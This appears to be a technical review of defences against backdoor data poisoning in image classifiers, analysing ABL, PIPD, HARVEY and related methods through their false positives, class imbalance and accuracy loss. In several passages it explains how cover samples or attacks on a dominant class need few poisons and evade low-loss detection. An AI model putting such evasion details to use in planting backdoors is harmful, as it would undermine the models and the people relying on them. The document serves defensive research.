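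Chen and colleagues name the attack inconsistently, as "A-Patch" in their results and "Adaptive-Blend" in their appendix, and don't mention cover samples. They also leave it out of their main comparison of isolation quality. In a separate test, PIPD found at least 99.68% of this attack's poisons, but they had assembled the starting set by hand, with true poisons making up 20% to 80% of it. The test shows that PIPD can recover from many false positives, but it leaves out the step that cover samples disrupt, which is finding the initial poisons by their low loss.

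Their results for ABL suggest that the data had no cover samples, or too few to matter. ABL reduced the ASR of the same attack to 4.77%, which would be hard to explain if its isolated set had contained almost no poisons. The undefended ASR was also higher than the 82% that Guo and colleagues measured at the same poison rate, as expected without conflicting labels.

Training time is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues list 200 epochs before PIPD's first split, while Guo and colleagues reused ABL's split after 10 epochs. With longer training, a network might fit the poisoned images despite the cover samples, and a later split could then find some of them. But Guo and colleagues report that PIPD worked when they left the cover samples out, so training time alone is a less likely explanation. Running PIPD with both the cover samples and the longer training would settle the question.

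## Classes of unequal size

Low-loss isolation applies one cutoff to the whole training set, but networks don't learn all classes at the same speed. If class k has n_k clean images, and a share C_k(t) of them has a loss below the cutoff t, the class contributes n_k · C_k(t) false positives. A large class would contribute more than a small one even if both were equally easy to learn. A large class is also easier to learn, because the network trains on more examples of it.

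Some classes are easier even when all have the same size. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) reports that a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 is almost certain about most images in visually distinctive classes, while its confidence varies much more for cats and dogs. This is only indirect evidence about the first few epochs, but it fits Chen and colleagues' view that differences in average loss between classes cause some of ABL's errors.

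### Why large classes reach a low loss first

Before a network can recognise anything, large classes have a lower loss simply because their labels are more common, as with the target class in half-poisoned data. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in two kinds of unequal data, long-tailed and step-imbalanced. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. In long-tailed data, class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. At a ratio of 100, the CIFAR-10 classes run from 5,000 images down to 50, each about 60% the size of the one before. For step imbalance, they kept one class at full size and cut the other nine to the same smaller size.

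The next table gives the loss of a network that has learned only how common each label is in step-imbalanced CIFAR-10. The figures are calculated rather than measured, and they do not account for the poisoned samples.

| Imbalance ratio | Training images | Loss on the large class | Loss on each small class | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 27,500 | 1.70 | 2.40 | 2.27 |
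| 10 | 9,500 | 0.64 | 2.94 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 5,450 | 0.09 | 4.69 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 5,225 | 0.04 | 5.34 | 0.27 |

When the large class has 100 times as many images as the small one, every clean image in the large class has a loss below 0.1 before the network can tell any two images apart.

Real networks often get worse on the smaller class before they learn it. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 two-class datasets, mostly small tables of measurements. Within three epochs, accuracy on the larger class reached at least 99%. Accuracy on the smaller class usually fell to zero first, while its loss rose. But in one dataset with a class ratio of 110, the network learned both classes equally fast because they were well separated. In another with a similar ratio, the smaller class had about 1,300 examples, and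 the network learned it more slowly but without the initial collapse. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) had already offered a theory of this early drop and also found it in training with more than two classes.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tracked the order in which a network learned four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network could tell the large classes apart by step 40 and the small ones only by step 183. In their simplified model, the time to learn a class is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so if the large classes are 100 times the size of the small ones, the network learns them about ten times sooner. The model leaves out what the images look like, so it can't account for well-separated classes.

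The square-root rule also gives a rough estimate of how quickly a model learns poisons compared with clean images. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest treating the poisons as a class of their own. If the trigger were as hard to recognise as a clean class of 5,000 images, 150 poisons would take almost six times as long to learn as that class, and 5,000 poisons would take the same time. A simple trigger reduces or eliminates the delay for the 150 poisons.

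### Attacks on the largest class

Lin, Yu and colleagues put a BadNets trigger on images from the nine small classes and relabelled them as the large one. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they used 18 poisoned images with step imbalance and 45 with long-tailed data. In both cases, the attack success rate rose with the imbalance ratio, although the number of poisoned images stayed the same.

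This comparison exaggerates the effect of imbalance, because cutting the small classes also shrinks the dataset. Eighteen poisoned samples are 0.03% of the balanced set but about 0.3% of the step-imbalanced set at a ratio of 200. In a fairer test, Lin, Yu and colleagues held the poison rate at 0.3%, so the number of poisoned samples fell from about 180 to about 18 as the imbalance grew. With a trigger of moderate strength, the attack success rate was 39.2% with equal classes, 49.4% at a ratio of 10 and 99.5% at a ratio of 200.

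Part of the rise in ASR may not come from the trigger, since a network trained on such data also misclassifies some ordinary images as the largest class. With a trigger too faint to work well, the ASR still rose from 14.3% to 36.0%. But that bias is too small to explain an ASR close to 100%. An attacker who targets the largest class therefore seems to need very few poisons, which is already a difficult case for low-loss isolation.

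### ABL's recall under step imbalance

Lin, Yu and colleagues also tested ABL itself, as one of twelve existing detectors they ran on step-imbalanced CIFAR-10. The table gives ABL's recall for five attacks.

| Attack | Equal classes | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.4% | 23.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blend | 90.2% | 36.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trojan | 85.0% | 15.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
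| SIG | 85.1% | 10.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet | 78.6% | 60.3% | 47.5% | 10.2% | 0% |

Two other detectors in the comparison, *ASSET* and confusion training, use training loss in different ways. Neither found any BadNets poisons at a ratio of 100. TED, which follows how the network's representation of an input changes from layer to layer, still found 76.9%. The paper's own detector, RPP, adds random noise to each image and flags those whose predicted probabilities hardly change. It found all the BadNets poisons at a ratio of 100 and 83.3% at 200, but it needs about 100 images known to be clean. At 200, its FPR was 14.3%, which means it wrongly flagged roughly 750 clean images.

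Lin, Yu and colleagues attribute ABL's failure to an isolation rate far below the poison rate, which often left only two or three poisons in the isolated set. A small isolated set can explain a low recall but not a recall of zero. For BadNets at a ratio of 10, recall was zero and the FPR was 0.2%, so ABL isolated about 19 images, all of them clean. If ABL had ranked the samples well, even a set this small would have consisted of poisons.

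The large class is a likely source of those false positives. A poisoned image labelled as the large class starts with the same low loss as the clean members of that class. As the network learns to recognise the small classes, it also starts to recognise the original object in the poisoned image, and the loss on the false label rises unless the network has also learned the trigger. Lin, Yu and colleagues describe part of this process when they explain why confusion training fails. In their account, clean images get a low loss because the network assigns most of them to the majority class.

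LGA could make this worse. If its switch acts on the average loss of a batch, then at a ratio of 100, a network that has learned only the label frequencies already has an average loss below the usual threshold of 0.5. Training would then start raising the loss before the network had to learn the trigger. But this can't be the whole explanation, because recall was already zero for four attacks at a ratio of 10, where the average loss of such a network would still be 1.73.

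WaNet is the most useful exception. At a ratio of 10, ABL isolated 47.5% of WaNet's poisons and 7.3% of the clean images, so a poison was about 6.5 times as likely to be isolated as a clean image. At a ratio of 100, it was still 6.4 times as likely. The ranking hardly changed, and recall fell mainly because ABL isolated a smaller share of the data. Lin, Yu and colleagues kept the ASR of every attack above 90%, so they may have needed more poisons for WaNet than for BadNets, but they don't give the poison rates for this comparison.

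Results on GTSRB also suggest that unequal classes alone don't make ABL fail when poisons are common. The largest GTSRB classes have about ten times as many images as the smallest, yet ABL's precision was 100% at a poison rate of 10%. The steep fall between equal classes and a ratio of 2 is hard to attribute to class size, since the largest class still makes up only 18% of the data. The unbalanced dataset is also smaller, so it has fewer training steps per epoch and, at a fixed poison rate, fewer poisons. Running ABL on a balanced dataset of the same size, with the same number of poisons, would show how much of the fall comes from imbalance.

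### When the target class is rare

Errors in one class matter more when the class is small. Suppose ABL isolates 500 clean truck images from balanced CIFAR-10. Deleting them would remove a tenth of the class. If accuracy on trucks then fell by 5 points, average accuracy would fall by only half a point.

Long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 has about 12,400 images, only 50 of them in the smallest class. If that class is the target and the poison rate is 1%, the target label covers 174 images, of which 124 (71%) are poisoned. Pang and colleagues also observe that poisons dominate a rare target class. If 30 of the 50 clean images end up in the isolated set, deleting that set removes 60% of the class's clean images, but the FPR is only 0.24%. The damage would hardly affect overall accuracy on test data with the same class proportions, because the class makes up only 0.4% of the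 images.

Lin, Yu and colleagues report results for rare target classes only for their own detector, so ABL's behavior here is inferred. Early in training, a single loss cutoff should mostly spare these 50 clean images, because a network that has learned only the label frequencies has a loss of 4.3 on them and 0.9 on the largest class. The poisoned images also start at 4.3, so they stand out only after the network has learned the trigger. The clean images are at risk if the split is made late or if the rare class is visually easy.

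Unlearning could harm the rare class even if the isolated set contained only poisons. Clean-label poisons create the same kind of imbalance, but here it is much larger. The 50 clean images would make up 0.4% of the kept set, so at equal loss, training would push against the rare label on triggered images nearly 250 times as hard as it would push to keep that label on clean ones. The network would also have only those 50 images to learn how clean images of the class differ from triggered ones.

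Research on data pruning, which removes training examples to save computing time, supports the concern about deletion. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports that removing either the easiest or the hardest images from ImageNet, as ranked by a single score, made the remaining class sizes more unequal. Only random removal avoided this. According to *DRoP* (2024), pruning often widens the accuracy gap between classes while average accuracy stays high.

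### Selecting examples class by class

Isolating the same share of every class keeps a large or easy class from filling the suspect set, but it also limits precision. The defender has to group images by their given labels, and usually only one label contains poisons. In that case, precision can't exceed the target label's share of the training set. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, that limit is about 19%, even if the ranking within each label is perfect.

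Taking the same number of images from each of the ten labels lowers the limit on precision to 10%, so at least nine tenths of the isolated images are clean. Unlearning then has no advantage over relearning, because unlearning needs a precision above the poison rate.

Deletion works no better. Poisons make up about 53% of the images labelled "airplane" in this example, so to remove them all the defender would have to delete 53% of the images under every label, including some 21,300 clean images from the other nine. *DRoP* sets a separate removal quota for each class based on the network's errors on it, then removes images from the class at random. Such quotas could protect small classes from deletion, but a low quota for the target label would also protect the poisons in it.

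Another option is to reweight the loss. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis gave images from small classes more weight, the network learned all four digits by about step 70. But the weights depend on the label, so poisons labelled as a rare class would gain weight and those labelled as the largest class would lose it. Reweighting should therefore help isolate poisons when the target class is rare, but may make isolation harder in the attacks that Lin, Yu and colleagues tested.

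Two later defences select examples class by class for other purposes. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* presents ASD, which uses low loss to choose clean images. ASD starts with ten trusted images per class and, every five epochs, adds the ten images with the lowest loss in each class, because training can collapse when the clean pool is small and its classes are unequal. After 60 epochs, it drops the class quotas and takes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, which lets in fewer poisoned images from the target class.

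The quotas work only if every class has enough clean images to fill them. By the end of the first stage, ASD would put roughly 120 images per class in the clean pool. In the long-tailed example, the target label has only 50 clean images, so at least 70 poisons would enter the pool even if the loss ranked every clean image ahead of every poison.

HARVEY, the defence that Zhao and Wressnegger propose, trains a temporary model on suspected poisons so that it learns the backdoor as strongly as possible. If a class has almost disappeared from the suspect set, HARVEY adds that class's lowest-loss images until the set contains at least 1% of the class's original number of images. These additions keep the temporary model from forgetting the class. They are mostly clean, which would be a serious fault if the suspect set were meant for deletion, but a later step recovers clean images from it. The minimum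 is 50 images for a class of 5,000 but only half an image for a class of 50, so it gives the rarest classes almost no protection.

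## Clean accuracy lost through false positives

In a dataset with no poisoned images, every image that ABL isolates is a false positive, and the FPR equals the isolation rate. A defender who can't tell whether data are poisoned will sometimes run ABL on clean data, where it can only do harm. Li and colleagues ran ABL on three unpoisoned datasets at the usual isolation rate of 1%.

| Data set | Images isolated | Clean accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy with ABL | Points lost |
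|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 89.12% | 88.41% | 0.7 |
| GTSRB | 393 | 97.87% | 96.41% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet subset | 124 | 89.93% | 88.31% | 1.6 |

These losses are small, although the error rate on GTSRB rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, about 70% more mistakes. Three other defences, which repair a trained model and isolate no training images, lost more clean accuracy on all three datasets.

The comparison may be unfair because Li and colleagues used image augmentation with ABL but not when they trained their backdoored models. If they also trained the clean baseline without augmentation, the table understates how much accuracy ABL loses. They don't say whether they did, but their other results suggest that the baseline used augmentation. Without a defence, average accuracy under six attacks was 83.9% with 5,000 poisons and 83.7% with 500. Removing the last 500 poisons is unlikely to have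 raised accuracy to the clean baseline's 89.12%, so the baseline was probably trained differently. In that case, the accuracy losses in the table are roughly right, or slightly too high because ABL used augmentation for only part of its training.

The learning rate for unlearning also affects clean accuracy. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that the rate in ABL's official code was too high and significantly reduced accuracy on unpoisoned data, so its experiments used 0.0001, the rate Li and colleagues give in their paper. Guo and colleagues, who say they followed the official code, list a rate of 0.0005. The released code therefore seems to unlearn at five times the published rate, and anyone who runs it unchanged may lose more accuracy than the table shows.

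### Larger losses in later replications

Two later studies ran ABL on poisoned data and found much larger losses. The table gives averages over all the attacks in each test.

| Study | Data set and network | Without a defence | With ABL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.04% | 89.41% | 4.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 86.28% | 83.95% | 2.3 |
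| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.73% | 88.49% | 5.2 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.64% | 82.82% | 6.8 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 | 57.02% | 47.17% | 9.9 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, ABL lost about a sixth of the accuracy that the undefended network had.

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose average accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 rose from 83.55% to 84.76% with ABL. Li and colleagues and Zhao and Wressnegger both tested WideResNet-16-1 against BadNets, Trojan, Blend, CL and Dynamic. Averaged over these five attacks, ABL raised accuracy from 83.9% to 86.4% in Li and colleagues' study, a gain of 2.5 points, and lowered it from 90.1% to 82.4% in Zhao and Wressnegger's, a loss of 7.7 points. About three fifths of the gap between these changes comes from the difference in undefended accuracy, and the missing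 augmentation is the likely reason. The rest comes from the difference in accuracy with ABL, and the faster unlearning in the released code could account for some of it.

The number of false positives doesn't explain why ABL lowers clean accuracy more under some attacks than others. The next table combines two sets of results from Chen and colleagues, with the number of wrongly isolated images calculated from the FPR.

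| Attack | Clean images isolated | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with ABL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 1,040 | 93.53% | 92.46% | 1.1 |
| CL | 680 | 94.84% | 87.60% | 7.2 |
| Dynamic | 670 | 93.51% | 93.45% | 0.1 |
| BadNets | 320 | 93.58% | 92.48% | 1.1 |
| Refool | 310 | 94.81% | 82.17% | 12.6 |
| Blend | 300 | 94.00% | 91.90% | 2.1 |
| SIG | 230 | 93.62% | 91.40% | 2.2 |

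Trojan had the most false positives but one of the smallest losses in clean accuracy, while Refool had less than a third as many false positives and the largest loss. Across the seven attacks, false positives and accuracy loss are slightly negatively correlated. Chen and colleagues may have used a different isolation rate when they measured accuracy, so the two sets of figures might not come from the same runs. Still, if wrongly isolated images were the main cause of the loss, one would expect attacks with more false positives to lose more accuracy, at least roughly.

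### The part played by unlearning itself

Unlearning can lower accuracy even when the isolated images are all poisons. In the comparison described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply with ABL's unlearning but not with PIPD's, although both used the same isolated images. They don't say which isolated set they used, but if it was PIPD's, it contained almost no clean images, since PIPD's FPR was 0% for six of seven attacks.

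PIPD stops unlearning an image once the network no longer predicts its given label. With ten classes, this happens when the label's probability is between 50% and 10%, which is a loss between 0.69 and 2.3. ABL has no such limit, and Chen and colleagues blame excessive unlearning for the lost accuracy.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The experiment raised the loss on images known to contain the trigger, so there were no false positives. One or two epochs of this training could remove the backdoor about as well as the paper's own method, but further training often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy.

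The Tiny-ImageNet results from Zhao and Wressnegger also suggest that false positives did not cause most of the accuracy loss. ABL failed against Blend, which suggests that its isolated set was mostly clean, and succeeded against BadNets, which suggests that it found the poisoned samples. If false positives had caused most of the loss, accuracy should have fallen further under Blend, but it fell by 7.8 points under Blend and 10.8 under BadNets. Without measured precision, this evidence is only suggestive.

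False positives probably contribute to the loss of clean accuracy at higher isolation rates. Li and colleagues raised the isolation rate from 1% to 20% and attribute the fall in clean accuracy to the larger number of examples being unlearned. At their usual poison rate of 10%, isolating 20% of the examples would give a false positive rate of 11% even with a perfect ranking.

Under the printed formula, the total weight of unlearning doesn't rise with the isolation rate. Each isolated image has (1 − p)/p times the weight of a kept one, which is 99 at a rate of 1% and 4 at 20%. The share of the total that falls on clean images does change, and is at least half at 20%. The released code may behave differently, because Guo and colleagues describe this stage as training on the isolated images alone. One epoch would then involve twenty times as many training steps at an isolation rate of 20% as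 at 1%, so the model would undergo far more unlearning. Repeating the sweep with only true poisons in the isolated set, up to a rate of 10%, would separate this effect from that of false positives.

### Unlearning, deleting or removing the label

A defender can also delete the suspected images, or keep them and ignore their labels. Both methods tolerate far more false positives. The table shows results for five defences that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, averaged over the seven attacks for which they reported both FPR and accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

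| Defence | What happens to the suspects | Average FPR | Clean images flagged | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | unlearned without a limit | 1.07% | 510 | −3.8 points |
| PIPD | unlearned until no longer predicted | 0.06% | 30 | +0.5 points |
| NONE | apparently left out of training | 17.62% | 8,400 | −0.3 points |
| ASD | kept without their labels | 47.70% | 22,700 | −0.7 points |
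| DBD | kept without their labels | 48.92% | 23,200 | −2.4 points |

ASD flagged more than forty times as many clean images as ABL but lost less than a fifth as much accuracy. NONE, which also resets neurons that it links to the backdoor, often failed to stop the attack. Its high accuracy still shows that a network can perform well without thousands of the clean images. Chen and colleagues infer from this accuracy that NONE isolated too few samples, but that is hard to reconcile with the false positive rate they measured.

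HARVEY is the clearest example of deletion. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it against BadNets with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and it had 100% recall and 55.69% precision. It discarded about 8,980 images, of which 3,980 were clean (an FPR of 8.8%), yet ResNet18's accuracy fell only from 93.80% to 93.34%. Against Trojan, HARVEY deleted about 1,700 clean images and accuracy rose from 93.58% to 93.96%, so differences of half a point may be mostly chance. Zhao and Wressnegger also ran ABL with its published settings, under which it isolates 500 images, and accuracy in the BadNets test fell to 90.67%.

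Li and colleagues retrained models after discarding different fractions of the images. Clean accuracy was 85.24% after they discarded 1% and 86.02% after they discarded 20%, even though the larger deletion removed at least 5,000 clean images. The 20% result can't be compared with unlearning at the same rate, because the ABL figures in the paper's table for a 20% isolation rate probably come from the 1% run. ABL's accuracy (86.11%) and ASR (3.04%) are identical at the two rates.

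Deletion does hurt accuracy when it removes too many clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the reverse cross-entropy in HARVEY with ordinary cross-entropy, and accuracy fell to between 84.07% and 89.85% across four attacks. They explain that too few clean images remained for the final training. The threshold they give, 5.0, would explain this if it applied to the ordinary cross-entropy, because HARVEY would then have flagged every image whose label received a probability above 0.7% from its reference model. The usual threshold flags only those above 50%. Deletion is also more harmful when the false positives come mainly from one class.

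Keeping the suspected images without their labels doesn't seem to recover much of the accuracy lost by deleting them. When Zhao and Wressnegger used the images HARVEY had discarded as unlabelled data, accuracy rose by 0.8 points under Blend but fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points under the other three attacks, and the final training took six times as long. DBD, which relies on unlabelled training throughout, took 19 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about half an hour each for ordinary training and ABL.

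### Why deleting a clean image costs less

Deleting an image removes its influence on training, but the network can usually learn much the same features from other images of the same class. That influence is also small for images with a low loss, because their gradients are close to zero. Low-loss isolation therefore tends to select the clean images whose deletion affects the network least.

In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) chose subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set by keeping the images about which a network was least certain. Networks trained on these subsets were about as accurate as one trained on the full clean dataset, even though the subsets left out the images a low-loss filter would tend to flag.

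ABL's unlearning reverses the influence of an image instead of removing it. The push also gets stronger as the loss rises, because the gradient on the label's raw score grows from 0.01 at a loss of 0.01 to 0.63 at a loss of 1 and 0.99 at a loss of 5. Unlike ordinary training, unlearning has no target to slow down near. Zhao and Wressnegger give a similar reason for avoiding it in their newer defence, which instead lowers the network's confidence with label smoothing, whose fixed target still ranks the correct label highest.

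The damage also spreads to other clean images, just as unlearning a few poisoned images affects every poisoned image with the same trigger. A clean truck in the isolated set shares features such as wheels and a cab with trucks in the kept set, so raising the loss on it tends to raise the loss on them. A truck that is learned easily is probably typical, so it shares more features with the others.

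On unpoisoned data, the kept images can largely offset this. If the false positives are spread evenly over the classes and resemble the kept images, the two means in ABL's unlearning loss are nearly equal and their gradients nearly cancel. Unlearning then does little to remove the features that the two sets share. This could be why Li and colleagues lost less than one point of accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, although their low learning rate would also have limited the damage. The offset disappears if training uses only the isolated images, as Guo and colleagues describe.

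### A rough relation between FPR and accuracy

Guo and colleagues' defence gives a rough idea of how accuracy changes as unlearning includes more clean images. It starts from a small set of trusted images and gives a negative weight to training images whose internal features are far from those of the trusted set, so that training raises the loss on those images. They reported these pairs of FPR and clean accuracy while choosing the defence's settings on CIFAR-10. The number of clean images is calculated.

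| FPR | Clean images flagged, roughly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 92% |
| 7% | 3,400 | 87% |
| 11% | 5,300 | 85% |
| 31% | 15,000 | 67% |

With unlearning, each additional point of false positive rate (FPR) goes with a loss of about 0.9 points of accuracy. HARVEY deletes the samples it suspects, and its loss under BadNets was about 0.05 points per point of FPR. Both tests used CIFAR-10 and a form of ResNet18, but the gap almost certainly exaggerates the difference between unlearning and deletion.

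Guo and colleagues say that unlearning misclassified clean images lowers accuracy, but they did not vary the FPR on its own. They changed settings that can affect accuracy directly, such as the number of trusted images and the amount of augmentation. In the last row, they cut the number of augmented copies of each image from six to one. The network therefore trained on far less varied data, which would lower its accuracy even with no false positives.

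Low accuracy probably also contributes to a high FPR. The defence accepts as clean only images whose labels match the network's predictions, so it flags more clean images when the network is less accurate. A majority vote over the predictions can correct some mistakes when the defence uses six copies, but not when it uses one. A cleaner test of how false positives affect accuracy would add a known number of clean images to a fixed set of true poisons, then either unlearn or delete the whole set with all other settings unchanged.

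## Whether refinement repairs a bad first split

Several later defences use the low-loss images only as a starting sample of suspected poisons. They look for another property that sets these images apart, then search the whole training set for images that share it. This can release clean images that the loss ranking wrongly isolated and find poisons that it missed, but only if the starting sample contains enough poisons to reveal the trigger.

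Suppose some feature of the network responds more strongly to poisons than to clean images, by an average of a. If poisons make up a share q of the initial suspects and a share r of the images the defence compares them with, the average responses of the two groups differ by (q − r) · a. The initial suspects can therefore be mostly clean and still reveal the trigger, as long as q is clearly above r. If q is below r, the difference is negative, so the trigger looks like a sign of a clean image.

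### Finding the channels that respond to the trigger

In PIPD, Chen and colleagues compare images by their effect on the network's channels, the individual feature detectors in each layer. It trains a network with LGA for 200 epochs, then takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects and the 20% with the highest loss as trusted images. For each channel, it calculates

discrepancy = (strongest response to any suspect) − (μ + 3σ)

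where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's response to the trusted images. In each layer, PIPD selects the channels with the largest discrepancies. It adds up their responses to every training image and uses the totals to divide the whole training set into two groups. The group it judges clean joins the trusted images, and PIPD repeats the search with the same suspects, for eight passes by default.

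The strongest response comes from a single image, so clean images among the suspects can't lower it as they would lower an average. Chen and colleagues tested this at a poison rate of 5% by assembling starting sets of 500 images by hand. Even when 400 of the 500 were clean, PIPD found at least 99.7% of all 2,500 poisons under each of five attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of clean images. However, they chose the clean images in the starting sets at random. Low-loss isolation picks the clean images that are easiest to learn. These may share strong features, such as the outline of a truck, and PIPD could mistake the channels that respond to those features for trigger channels.

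A single pass can split the data badly. At a poison rate of 20%, the first pass had an average FPR of about 30%, meaning it flagged about 12,000 clean images as poisoned. The table shows the ASR after training with the splits from one or more passes.

| Passes | BadNets | Blend | Trojan | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.81% | 98.73% | 56.22% | 1.65% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 50.46% | 13.75% | 1.45% |
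| 3 | 0.54% | 0.72% | 1.94% | 1.41% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 1.63% | 1.46% |

Chen and colleagues present the extra passes mainly as a remedy for false positives. But false positives alone would not leave a backdoor in the model, so the first pass must also have missed many BadNets and Blend poisons.

The choice of trusted images is a likely cause. The images with the highest loss are often unclear or unusual, so an ordinary truck may trigger the wheel channels more strongly than any of them does. As more typical images join the trusted set, μ + 3σ rises for the wheel channels and PIPD stops selecting them.

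Poisons that join the trusted set by mistake stay there, but later passes can still flag them because each pass divides the whole training set again. How many such mistakes PIPD can tolerate follows roughly from its formula. Suppose a channel has a response of a to every poison and 0 to every clean image. If poisons make up a share r of the trusted set, then μ = ra and σ = a√(r(1 − r)), and the discrepancy is

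a · (1 − r − 3√(r(1 − r)))

This is positive only when r is below 10%. With about 28,000 clean images in the trusted set, PIPD could miss up to about 3,100 poisons in the first pass and still find the channel in the second. That many poisons would easily produce an ASR of 99.81%, so the sudden recovery under BadNets is plausible.

After all the passes, PIPD's recall was above 98% and its FPR below 1.3% for these four attacks at every poison rate from 5% to 30%. Three other clustering algorithms gave almost the same results at 5%. Recall fell slightly as the poison rate rose, and at 30% PIPD missed about 230 of the 15,000 Trojan poisons. Chen and colleagues did not test poison rates below 5%.

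### A starting sample with almost no poisons

When Guo and colleagues ran PIPD at a poison rate of 5%, it removed most of ABL's false positives but did not recover the poisons ABL had missed. Its recall was 95% for the patch attack and 91% for Freq, compared with 95% and 93% for ABL. At a poison rate of 0.3%, PIPD's recall rounded to 0.00 for both attacks. With only 150 poisons in the data, this means it found none. Its FPR was 2%, so it also flagged about 1,000 clean images.

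PIPD began this test with the 2,500 images that ABL had isolated. Under the patch attack, only about 3 of them (0.12%) were poisoned. In the hardest test by Chen and colleagues, 20% of the suspected samples were poisoned.

PIPD uses the strongest response, so three poisons could be enough if the network already had a channel that responded strongly to the patch. After ten epochs, with so few poisons, it may not have had one. The other 2,497 suspects were easy clean images, and the channels that responded most strongly to them would have reflected ordinary objects. If there were no poisons among the suspects, PIPD would have no basis for selecting even a perfect trigger channel. Further passes don't help, because the suspects never change.

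PIPD's usual isolation rate of 1% wouldn't have helped either, since the lowest-loss 1% is part of the lowest-loss 5% and could contain at most the same three poisons. Longer training might have helped, because the network eventually learns the trigger. PIPD normally trains for much longer than ten epochs before its first split, but it appears not to have been tested at 0.3% with that schedule.

### Training a model to recognise poisons

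HARVEY, the defence by Zhao and Wressnegger, starts from a much larger sample. It trains a network normally for 20 epochs and takes the half of the training set with the lowest loss as suspects. At a poison rate of 10%, at least 80% of these suspects are clean, but the sample can contain all the poisons, including those with a higher loss than many clean images.

The loss it uses is reverse cross-entropy:

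reverse cross-entropy = C · (1 − probability of the given label)

C is a positive constant, −ln ε, where ε is a tiny number that replaces a probability of zero. The loss therefore lies between 0 and C, and HARVEY can use C/2 as a fixed threshold, which corresponds to a label probability of 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit and so no natural midpoint. The published settings are slightly inconsistent, since ε = 10⁻⁵ gives a threshold of 5.76 but the paper states 4.61. Using 4.61 with that ε would raise the cutoff from a label probability of 50% to 60%.

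HARVEY next trains a new network, the reference model, to be good at the backdoor and bad at the clean task. In each round, the model trains on suspects for ten epochs, then for one epoch unlearns the presumed clean images that it still classifies correctly. HARVEY then splits the whole training set again at C/2, and the next round trains on the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss. In a test with Blend on CIFAR-10, the split stabilised after about ten rounds.

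The unlearning step matters because the suspects include many clean images, from which the reference model also learns the clean task. When Zhao and Wressnegger left this step out, the final model's clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 81% and 88% across four attacks, and the ASR rose to as much as 8.14%.

By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it assigns a low loss to most clean images of the target class. HARVEY therefore checks the final suspects with the reference model from the first round, which can still partly perform the clean task and separates clean airplanes from poisons better. Suspects with a loss above C/2 under this model return to the clean set. HARVEY discards the rest and trains the final model from scratch on the clean set.

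The next table gives the precision and recall of HARVEY's final split, averaged over six attacks, with the range in brackets.

| Data set and network | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 67.4% (49.9–83.0%) | 99.7% (99.4–100%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 66.0% (55.7–74.6%) | 99.7% (98.5–100%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 | 90.9% (67.8–99.5%) | 99.7% (99.0–100%) |

About a third of the images HARVEY discarded on CIFAR-10 were clean, but losing them reduced the final model's accuracy only slightly. With WideResNet-16-1, HARVEY caught more than 99% of BadNets, Trojan and Blend poisons, while D-ST caught only 7% to 8% of each. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the difference to the small network struggling to learn the clean task, which HARVEY's reference model doesn't need to learn well.

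HARVEY also repaired two of ABL's worst failures on triggers that cover the whole image. It reduced the ASR to 0.07% for Blend on Tiny-ImageNet and to 1.22% for WaNet with ResNet18. The precision and recall reported for this Blend test match those for D-ST against Dynamic to two decimals, so one pair is probably a copying error. The low ASR still suggests that HARVEY found nearly all the Blend poisons. In the WaNet test it missed 73 poisons, more than Pan and colleagues' limit of 30, but apparently too few for the network to learn this faint trigger.

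Almost all these tests used a poison rate of 10%. The exception on Tiny-ImageNet was CL, which poisoned 500 of 100,000 images, or 0.5%. HARVEY found 495 of them and wrongly flagged about 235 clean images. But the attack had poisoned every image in one of the 200 classes, so the trigger appeared in every training image with that label. This is probably easier to learn than 150 patches on relabelled images from many classes.

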